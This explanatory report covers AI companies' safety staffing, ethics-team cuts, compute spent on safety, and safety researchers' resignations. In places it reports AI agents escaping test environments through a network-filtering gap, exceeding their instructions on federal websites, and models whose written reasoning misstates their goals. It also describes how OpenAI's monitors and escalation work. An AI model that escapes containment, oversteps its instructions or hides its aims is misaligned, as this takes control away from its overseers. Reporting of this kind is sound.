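Neither column is a fair comparison with Anthropic, although a critic could use the right-hand one to argue that Google neglects safety, particularly future risks, and a defender could answer with the left-hand one. Counting only Google DeepMind makes the denominator too small, because many of the people who sell Gemini work outside the lab, whereas Anthropic's total includes people who sell Claude. It also makes the numerator too small, because it leaves out Trust and Safety. Counting all of Google makes the denominator too large, because it includes people who work on maps, phones and advertising and have little to do with Gemini.

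The best comparison would count everyone at Google who works on Gemini and how many of them work on its safety. Google has not published either number. Even with full access to staff records, it would be hard to decide how to count, for example, a Trust and Safety employee who handles complaints about both Gemini and YouTube.

Anthropic's denominator, its total headcount, is simpler but changes quickly. The Verge reported more than 2,000 employees in late 2025, which suggests that Intelligibberish's figure of 1,500 for March 2026 was too low and that any safety share based on it is too high. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November 2026. By then, the Societal Impacts team would have needed about 22 members to keep the share of staff it had with nine.

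The share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety has probably fallen, given the company's early history, even if it never moved anyone off safety work. Nolan reports that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Nolan's sources, who include three former employees, say that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety at the centre.

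## What became of the safety and ethics teams at Microsoft, Meta and xAI?

By the end of 2023, Microsoft and Meta had each broken up a team that worked on present harms, moved most of its members to other jobs, and said that the work would continue. xAI had only a handful of safety staff to begin with, and by February 2026 former employees were saying that it had none. All three companies said they reorganised to build or release AI products faster.

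### Microsoft

Microsoft's ethics and society team, whose work counts as addressing present harms, helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. A separate group, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote the rules, but a former employee quoted in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* said product staff often didn't know how to use them. The ethics and society team's tools included Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause.

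Microsoft's ethics and society team was largest in 2020, when it had roughly 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven and transferred most of the others within the company. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that Microsoft's top executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". He also said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, because more of its work would happen inside product teams. Microsoft eliminated the team on 6 March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

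Microsoft told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for applying its principles. Two months later its president, Brad Smith, wrote that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. The seven people who lost their jobs would have been about 5% of that full-time total.

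The remaining staff may not have done the same work, though. Before Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions, the ethics and society team warned that users could copy living artists' styles by typing in the artists' names, and suggested blocking those names. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the team's concerns. If the employees are right, the team had limited influence over products even before it closed.

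In November 2025 Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division. He described its goal as "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people, works within set limits and stays under human control. This goal directly addresses loss of control, but the team's main job is to build advanced models. Most of its members are therefore not safety staff, and the announcement did not give the number who are.

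### Meta

Meta closed two safety and ethics teams in 14 months. The first, Responsible Innovation, considered the possible downsides of Meta's products. Meta disbanded it in September 2022, a year after a Meta vice president had promoted the team's work, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022).

The second was the Responsible AI team, which Meta set up in 2019 to make sure it developed and used AI fairly and safely, according to McKay's *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team*. In November 2023 Meta moved most of the team to its generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure. It did this to put more resources into generative AI, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023), which relays a report by The Information. The team had already been through layoffs earlier that year,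 and its size does not seem to be public.

IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* reported that, according to Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill, the members would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. They may have done so, but Meta did not say how much of their time was reserved for safety. An earlier assurance about the team had not lasted long. In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), written for a summit at the start of that November, Meta said it continued to invest in the Responsible AI team's work on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency.

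In 2025 Meta also changed how it checks new features for risks such as privacy violations and harm to children. Human reviewers had done most of this work. NPR reported in May that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said people would still review new and complex issues. In October it laid off some of its risk staff, saying automated checks had reduced the need for them.

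These cuts mainly affected work on present harms. They are weaker evidence about AI safety staff, because many of the features the reviewers covered on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp have little to do with AI models.

It is less clear who at Meta handles catastrophic risk. In June 2025 the company combined its work on advanced models in Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. Meta's policy on the most severe dangers, the Frontier AI Framework, is one of 12 such policies from AI developers listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The two technical safety teams that Meta listed for the Future of Life Institute in 2026 suggest that it has some staff for this work, but it is unclear how many.

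### Twitter and xAI

Elon Musk closed an ethics team at Twitter (now X) before he founded xAI. He took over Twitter in late October 2022 and laid off about half its employees within days. They included the machine learning ethics team, which studied bias in Twitter's algorithms, such as the one that cropped users' photos. Musk said there was no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* groups these cuts with those at Microsoft and Meta, although those two companies mostly reassigned their ethics staff instead of laying them off.

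At xAI, which Musk started in 2023, the safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin). Their job was to prevent major harms, for example by stopping users from building cyberweapons with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Similar teams at rivals such as OpenAI had dozens of people. Olson also counted two or three people at xAI for March 2026, but this may repeat the earlier figure, in which case it misses several departures in between.

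Three senior xAI staff announced in December 2025 that they were leaving. Gold, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, identifies them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety for post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. Their jobs probably covered both present harms and future risks.

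#### The sexual images

The same month, xAI built its image editor into X, which let anyone with an account tag Grok under a photo of a real person and ask it to remove their clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million as non-consensual. That is probably an overstatement, because researchers cited by Gold say the trend may have started with adult performers who asked for pictures of themselves.

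Siddiqui and colleagues report several earlier decisions that made the abuse more likely. xAI had told staff to skip sexual material when they labelled Grok's training data, so that the model would not learn to produce it, but had dropped that rule by the summer of 2025. One worker estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. Meanwhile, Musk was promoting a new measure of success, the number of seconds users spend talking to Grok.

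X had its own safety staff, who repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images but struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. Their main filter for images of child abuse compared uploads with a database of known pictures, so it would not automatically catch new ones made by Grok. More people at xAI might have helped with both problems, though they would also have needed Musk's support. A source told Gold that shortly before the scandal, Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image generator.

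In mid-January xAI blocked all users on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Washington Post reporters found that Americans could still make such images in the separate Grok app.

xAI already had a written safety policy when this happened. The risk management framework that xAI (2025) published the previous August concentrated on malicious use and loss of control. The company had therefore described its approach to some of the most extreme dangers in detail while it lacked the staff, or the will, to prevent a much more ordinary kind of abuse.

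#### The departures of early 2026

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. Within days two more co-founders left, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. Musk reorganised the company into four groups, none of them for safety: the main Grok model and voice; coding; images and video; and a project to simulate whole companies with AI agents. He said the reorganisation was meant to "improve speed of execution" and had "required parting ways with some people" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Musk reorgs xAI after X-odus*).

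*What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) quotes two anonymous former employees who had left before the reorganisation. One said that xAI had let its safety team go and that "safety is a dead org" there, but that basic filters against child abuse images remained. The other said that the company had "zero safety whatsoever". Neither said how many people xAI had dismissed, and it could have been very few, since the team had only two or three members.

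Musk didn't dispute that the team was gone. He replied that "Everyone's job is safety," that it was not "some fake department" meant to reassure outsiders, and that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* and points out that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team and that SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. He agrees that everyone should be responsible for safety, but argues that a company still needs specialists, as it does for security or recruiting.

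Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership post, alleges in a lawsuit that Ba rejected proposed safety mechanisms and fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored this. Field's second source, by contrast, said that Musk sees safety as a form of censorship. These accounts could both be true if Musk wanted tests for weapons but disliked limits on sexual content. Kim's complaint covers both present harms, such as discrimination, and future risks, such as weapons of mass destruction.

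Kim repeated the main allegations to the New York City Council in October 2026. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that a SpaceX manager at the hearing said she did not know about the firing.

#### Since the acquisition

More than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok have left since SpaceX bought xAI, as have all the co-founders except Musk, according to The Information. Those departures are from the whole Grok effort, so they are weak evidence of what happened to safety staff.

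xAI has nevertheless kept testing its models for dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 it published xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers malicious use, loss of control, and the model's ability to help with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. In September SpaceX released Grok 4.7 with new safeguards and reported record scores on two tests of how well a model blocks malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. Somebody at the company must be doing this work, but ordinary engineers could run the tests and train the refusals alongside their other duties.

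xAI also advertised for safety staff after the image scandal. It wanted engineers to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children, and a manager to deal with law enforcement. Another xAI advertisement, *Manager, Safety Operations*, is for someone to lead analysts who enforce the rules on Grok and X. It lists "minimizing existential risks" among the benefits of the job, although most of the duties concern harmful and illegal content. The company may also have a financial reason to hire for present harms. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that before its share sale, SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in lawsuits, partly over the sexual images.

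### Did long-term safety teams replace the ethics teams?

Some people suspect that AI companies cut their ethics teams to make room for teams that work on long-term safety. If so, staff or money should have moved from the ethics teams to the safety teams.

| Company | Present-harm staff lost | Work on future risks afterwards | Known safety team for future risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Ethics and society team, 2022–2023 | Written policy; superintelligence team with safety aims | Not clear |
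| Meta | Responsible AI team, 2023; risk reviewers, 2025 | Written policy; two technical safety teams | Probably, size unknown |
| Twitter | Machine learning ethics team, 2022 | None known | No |
| xAI | Heads of product safety and model behaviour, 2025 | Updated policy; tests of new models | Not since February 2026 |

At Microsoft and Meta, the staff went to product and infrastructure teams. Montgomery and Meta attributed the moves to the need to develop generative AI, and neither mentioned catastrophic risk. The two companies published their policies on such risks in February 2025, 23 months after Microsoft closed its team and 15 months after Meta did. That is a long gap if the closures were meant to free up resources for work on those risks.

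The claim is more plausible for the industry as a whole. OpenAI announced Superalignment four months after Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, and Microsoft had by then invested $11 billion in OpenAI. But different managers made the two decisions, and the salaries of the ethics team's seven members would have been tiny compared with that investment.

xAI fits the claim least well. It never had a large ethics team to replace, it lost senior staff on both kinds of harm within three months, and the jobs it advertised after the image scandal were mainly about present harms.

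## How much money and computing power goes to safety?

Headcounts leave out a large part of the cost of safety research, because AI experiments also need computing power, or compute. Two labs with 50 alignment researchers each could do very different amounts of work if one gave its researchers ten times as many chips. OpenAI has published two figures for safety compute, both 20% but of different totals. The first is much less compute than it sounds.

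### OpenAI's pledge of 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. The pledge therefore covered only future risks, and OpenAI gave no compute figure for its work on problems such as discrimination and addiction.

The words "to date" limit the pledge to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so any chips the company bought later don't add to it. Let C be the compute secured by then, measured as the amount OpenAI could use in a year. The pledge is 0.2C, or 0.05C a year if OpenAI spreads it evenly over the four years. Suppose OpenAI used C in the first year and tripled its use each year after that. The tripling is only an assumption, but compute at the leading labs has grown quickly, and any growth makes the pledge a smaller share of the total.

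The even spread is also just one way to read the 20%. A source told Kahn that the Superalignment team never learned how the company would calculate it. The figure might have meant 5% a year, 20% in each of the four years, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the compute in the last year. The table compares the first two.

| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's total use (assumed) | Pledge as a share of use, at 0.05C a year | Pledge as a share of use, at 0.2C a year |
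|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 3C | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 9C | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 27C | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| All four | 40C | 0.5% | 2% |

Even on the more generous reading, the pledge comes to less than 1% of OpenAI's compute by the fourth year. If the company's compute use only doubled each year, the share under the 5% reading would still fall to 0.6%.

OpenAI could also have met the literal terms of its promise by waiting until the fourth year and then providing the whole 0.2C at once, which would have taken 0.7% of that year's compute. But this would have been much less useful for the research, because OpenAI had given itself the same four years to solve the problem.

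### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In its quarterly compute budgets, OpenAI gave the team far less than it had pledged. Researchers could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but the company routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among the executives involved in the decisions. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but according to one source, the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

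These sources were all anonymous, but they agreed on the main point. Jan Leike also wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. Tech Brew doesn't specify whether this is a share of the compute secured by July 2023 or of what OpenAI was using at the time. In the example above, the two are the same in the first year, and 1% to 2% is well below the 5% that an even spread would require. OpenAI could have planned to provide most of the compute later, but it closed the team after ten months.

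The team's shortage of compute doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. The company had promised the compute to a research problem and expected many teams to contribute, so compute used by other teams could count. But those teams would have had to use a lot of it to make up for how little the main team received.

Senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to give 20% of its computing resources to safety research, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it would do so over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Kwon's letter added that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company. Altman made the same point in a post that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, describing the pledge as at least 20% for "safety efforts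 across the entire company". Neither said how much compute OpenAI had provided so far.

OpenAI was right that it had not promised all the compute to one team, but the pledge was for superintelligence alignment. "Safety efforts" could also include filters for self-harm or tests for discrimination, so the new wording extended a pledge about future risks to present harms, with no minimum for either. Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", so a reader could easily take it as a promise of 20% of all OpenAI's compute. In the fourth year of the example, that would be 5.4C, more than 100 times the 0.05C that the original pledge requires under an even spread.

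### The 20% cost of monitoring

The second figure dates from August 2026, the month after the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, which happens during training and testing as well as when customers use a product.

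The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and check the model's actions and any written reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The cost varies between workloads, presumably because some send many more suspicious cases to the later stages.

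It is harder to say how much these resources improve safety. Fortune (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, which found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to lie in that reasoning. The detectors that monitor a model's internal activity may also help, since they don't rely on what the model writes.

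Monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. OpenAI requires monitoring when models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for desired outcomes. It also requires monitoring whenever its more capable Astra models use tools. If the monitored work made up 10% of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add 2% to the company's total, and if it made up 30%, monitoring would add 6%.

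The two 20% figures also cover different work. The 2023 pledge was for research into methods that nobody had found yet, while monitoring is an ongoing part of using powerful models. The pledge is a fixed amount of compute, but monitoring uses more as the amount of monitored work grows. August 2026 falls in the fourth year of the pledge, when the example has OpenAI using 27C. If monitored work made up 1% of that compute, monitoring would use more than that year's even share of the pledge. OpenAI may therefore use more compute on monitoring in a year than it gave the Superalignment team in total.

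Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, reports that the company will not bill customers for the monitoring. Most of this monitoring counts as work on future risks, because OpenAI introduced it to contain models that may have critical cyber capabilities. The 20% figure doesn't cover the compute OpenAI uses to filter ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which would be a better guide to its spending on present harms.

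### Delay as a cost

Delaying a model for safety also costs a lab money, although the cost may never appear in a safety budget. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount.

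The delays affected research unevenly. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first, while many other Astra workloads were still waiting. For some weeks, safety research may have had a larger share of the working compute even if it received no extra chips. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

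OpenAI paused work on its latest models again in September. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, an agent had exploited a gap in network filtering on 20 September to reach a public chatbot outside its test environment. OpenAI stopped training the models, testing them and using them with tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, so the pause probably had little immediate effect on revenue. But OpenAI decided to begin a new training run instead of restarting the one in which the agent escaped, so much of the compute used for the old run was probably wasted.

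*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the training pause hours after disclosing that other agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. The company expected to have to pause again as new problems emerged. Its later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, about 11 days.

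A delayed release has a different cost, because the lab may lose sales while customers wait. On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", said Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The training pauses mainly concerned loss of control, but this delay concerns both present harms and future risks, because an agent that exceeds its instructions could also damage a customer's files or accounts today.

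Anthropic's finances give a rough idea of how much a pause can cost. Sacra, an investor research site, puts the company's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.863 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $107 million a day. A lab of that size would waste about $300 million if it left a fifth of its compute idle for two weeks. It would waste much less if it used those chips to serve customers or run safety experiments. Neither estimate includes the advantage competitors might gain in the meantime.

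In August Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to Constantin. 北京商报 reported that by late September, after Claude models escaped from outside security tests, the company had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training. That would be a large shift, since Olson counted about 170 full-time safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined in March. But the figure of 150 needs confirmation from another source, and "reliability" may include engineers who keep Claude running rather than make it safer. It also doesn't show how many of them work on present harms and how many on future risks.

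In November Anthropic announced that it had postponed a pretraining run, the first and usually largest stage in building a model. As with OpenAI's pauses, the cost depends on what Anthropic did with the chips it had reserved. A postponed run may cost less than an abandoned one because the lab has not yet used the compute.

### What the company filings add

In October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document companies usually file with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public in the United States. On the cover, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This duty gives directors a legal reason to pay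 for safety but doesn't set an amount.

Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. This total includes work on both Claude's capabilities and its safety, so it doesn't show how much went to safety or how that money was divided between present harms and future risks.

Salaries would probably make up only a small part of such a total. Suppose Anthropic had 200 safety researchers, each paid $500,000 a year, the top of the range in its alignment advertisement. They would be 4% of a workforce of 5,000, but their salaries for six months would come to $50 million, about 0.5% of the research total. Shares in the company could make their pay much higher. Even so, whether safety gets 1% or 10% of the research budget probably depends more on how much compute the researchers use than on how many there are.

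Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has also grown quickly, from $4.381 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.808 billion in the same months of 2026, according to Sacra. Spending on safety compute would have had to more than quadruple to keep the same share. The total covers more than serving customers, but it isn't broken down by type of work. It presumably includes both the cost of running filters on customers' conversations and the cost of alignment experiments.

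Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. None of his ten main takeaways from the filing is a figure for safety spending. He argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it presents slower development as a step for the whole industry, not one it would take alone. He worries more about extreme risks than most investors do, and would notice such omissions. But a filing for investors may be a poor guide to what a company will do, since the company has a reason to sound like an ordinary business. Anthropic announced its postponed run only a month later.

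*Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) says that SpaceX's filing, which covers xAI, revealed a reported contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for xAI's compute. The figure doesn't show what share of compute either company uses for safety.

SpaceX set aside $500 million or more for lawsuits, partly over Grok's sexual images. This reserve is more closely connected to present harms, and equals about 12 days of payments under the Anthropic contract. It does not belong in a safety budget, because it is an estimate of what past harm may cost the company, and a lab that spent more on prevention might need a smaller reserve.

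### Outside grants and a proposed minimum

Labs also pay for safety work by people they don't employ, as OpenAI does through its safety fellowship. A count of a lab's staff leaves out this work, and a figure for its own research spending might too.

Anthropic's charitable giving is large enough that even a small share would be significant funding for AI safety. Sacra reports that the company had about $2 billion of donation-matching charges in the third quarter of 2026, presumably to match gifts by its employees. Sacra doesn't divide the money by cause, so it might go to AI safety, medicine or anything else. If 5% went to AI safety, that would be $100 million, twice the six-month salaries of the 200 researchers in the example above. The recipients would decide how to divide it between present harms and future risks.

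In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethics. For Anthropic, a third of the research total for the first half of 2026 would be about $3.2 billion. Unlike OpenAI's 2023 pledge, this minimum would grow with a lab's budget.

Because the proposal combines safety and ethics, a lab could reach a third with alignment research alone and spend nothing on discrimination or distressed users. The proposal would also need a rule for counting work that makes a model both safer and more useful. Training on human feedback is the obvious example, since a lab that counted all of it as safety could report a much larger share without changing its work.

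## What do resignations and dismissals show?

People who leave AI companies sometimes explain why, and their accounts include information that budgets and headcounts don't. They rarely complain about how companies divide safety staff between present harms and future risks. Most who give a reason say that the company puts products or speed ahead of safety as a whole, or that it limits what its staff can say.

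Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, appears to have given the only public estimate of how many safety staff a lab has lost. In August 2024, he said that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

### From about 30 people to about 16

Goldman describes AGI safety as work to ensure that a future AGI system does not pose a catastrophic danger. Kokotajlo's estimate of 30 staff therefore covers people who work on future risks and excludes those who work on the safety of current models. It may also miss some who work on future risks. OpenAI's Superalignment team still had about 25 members when it closed in May 2024, which leaves only about five of the 30 for other teams, such as Preparedness and AGI Readiness.

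Kokotajlo estimated how many of the original group remained, not how many people were doing the work by August. If OpenAI had hired ten new AGI safety researchers, it would have had 26, a fall of only 13%. He had also been gone for four months and presumably relied partly on friends who still worked there. Even an insider might have struggled to count the researchers. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so scattered inside OpenAI that it was hard to tell who was working on them.

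The names in Goldman's article make Kokotajlo's estimate more credible. She lists ten people who left, including Superalignment's two leaders, and Kokotajlo is the eleventh. If he counted all eleven, they account for most of the 14-person drop.

The loss is also probably too large to be normal turnover. If a fifth of the staff left in an ordinary year, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months. Even if Kokotajlo's figures were off by a few and the group had gone from, say, 28 to 18, losing ten people would still be unusual.

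Kokotajlo described the departures as people "sort of individually giving up" while OpenAI shifted its attention to products. He could not speak for all of them, but suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk, but its statement gave no staff numbers.

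The departures may also have affected work on present harms. Goldman points out that AGI safety researchers developed some of the most effective ways to stop current models from using racist language or writing malware. But some researchers who stayed continued similar projects on other teams.

### The reasons people gave

Jan Leike gave the best-known explanation when he resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that he had been disagreeing with the company's leadership (Fortune, 2025) and that his team had been short of compute. He was complaining that OpenAI favored products over safety, not present harms over future risks. In reply, Altman and Brockman stressed the testing of models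 in development.

Miles Brundage, who resigned that October after more than six years, cited limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons. According to *Obsolete*, he also thought no leading lab was ready for AGI and disagreed with Altman about China. Brundage wanted the US and China to cooperate on AI safety and warned that a zero-sum attitude would lead to cutting corners. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him, left later. She cited changes in the workplace culture and in her ability to do safety work, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*.

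Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported Brundage's resignation alongside another former OpenAI researcher's accusation that the company broke copyright law when it trained its models. Brundage was worried about systems that did not exist yet, while the other researcher objected to how OpenAI had built the ones it was already selling.

Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 is harder to interpret. He led the Safeguards Research team, and his farewell letter warned that "the world is in peril". But he didn't say specifically why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He wrote only that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions.

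Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) blames pressure to release products faster and compete harder. Neither appears in the lines it quotes from Sharma's letter, which list bioweapons and other crises alongside AI. Sharma's work covered both sycophancy and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, so we can't tell from his job which kind of harm he thought Anthropic was neglecting, if any.

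Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week over a present harm. In an essay for The New York Times she expressed "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertising and about ChatGPT's potential to manipulate its users.

#### David Robinson on staffing

David Robinson's criticism was more about staffing than most. He said he had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major products, which cover both present harms and future risks. After leaving in autumn 2026, he wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) includes long passages from the essay.

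Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing systems and improving the safeguards when something goes wrong. He argued that this guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He thought AI companies should operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, but in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe. His complaint is about the kind of expertise OpenAI hires, and an engineer from an airline could work on either present harms or future risks.

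An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both in September. The training pause fits both Robinson's description and OpenAI's, because it came after an agent escaped. The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for OpenAI's description, because the company held that model back before customers could use it.

#### Departures that say little about safety staff

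In October, CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) carried a video about testimony by an "Anthropic whistleblower". The whistleblower is almost certainly Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He was due to appear before the New York City Council on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, were also expected to testify.

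Coxon's warning was mainly about loss of control, and his resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days. But he had spent three years in pretraining research at the two companies, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He was not on the safety staff, so his departure from Anthropic did not reduce their number.

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, worked on present harms, but she declined to comment on why she left. An OpenAI spokesperson said that ethics at the company "doesn’t live with one owner or team", according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). Bakalar had similarly argued at a conference that an AI developer should never depend on one person as its moral centre. Her exit is therefore poor evidence of a protest.

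| Person | Work and its code | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | Alignment; future | Product pressure, resources |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | AGI readiness; both | Limits on publishing |
| Rosie Campbell, OpenAI | Policy research; probably both | Internal culture |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Safeguards research; both | Nothing specific |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Research; unclear | Advertising, manipulation of users |
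| Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI | Ethics; present | None |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Pretraining; not safety staff | Race to build more powerful AI |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | Safety reports; both | Internal culture, speed |

None of these reasons was that a company had assigned too many people to one kind of harm and too few to the other. Leike's comes closest, because his team worked only on future risks and thought it was short of resources. Hitzig's case suggests that commercial pressure can also damage work on present harms. If products take priority over both kinds of safety work, the total effort could shrink while the division of staff stays the same.

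### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Wang was a program manager on the safety team, and Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

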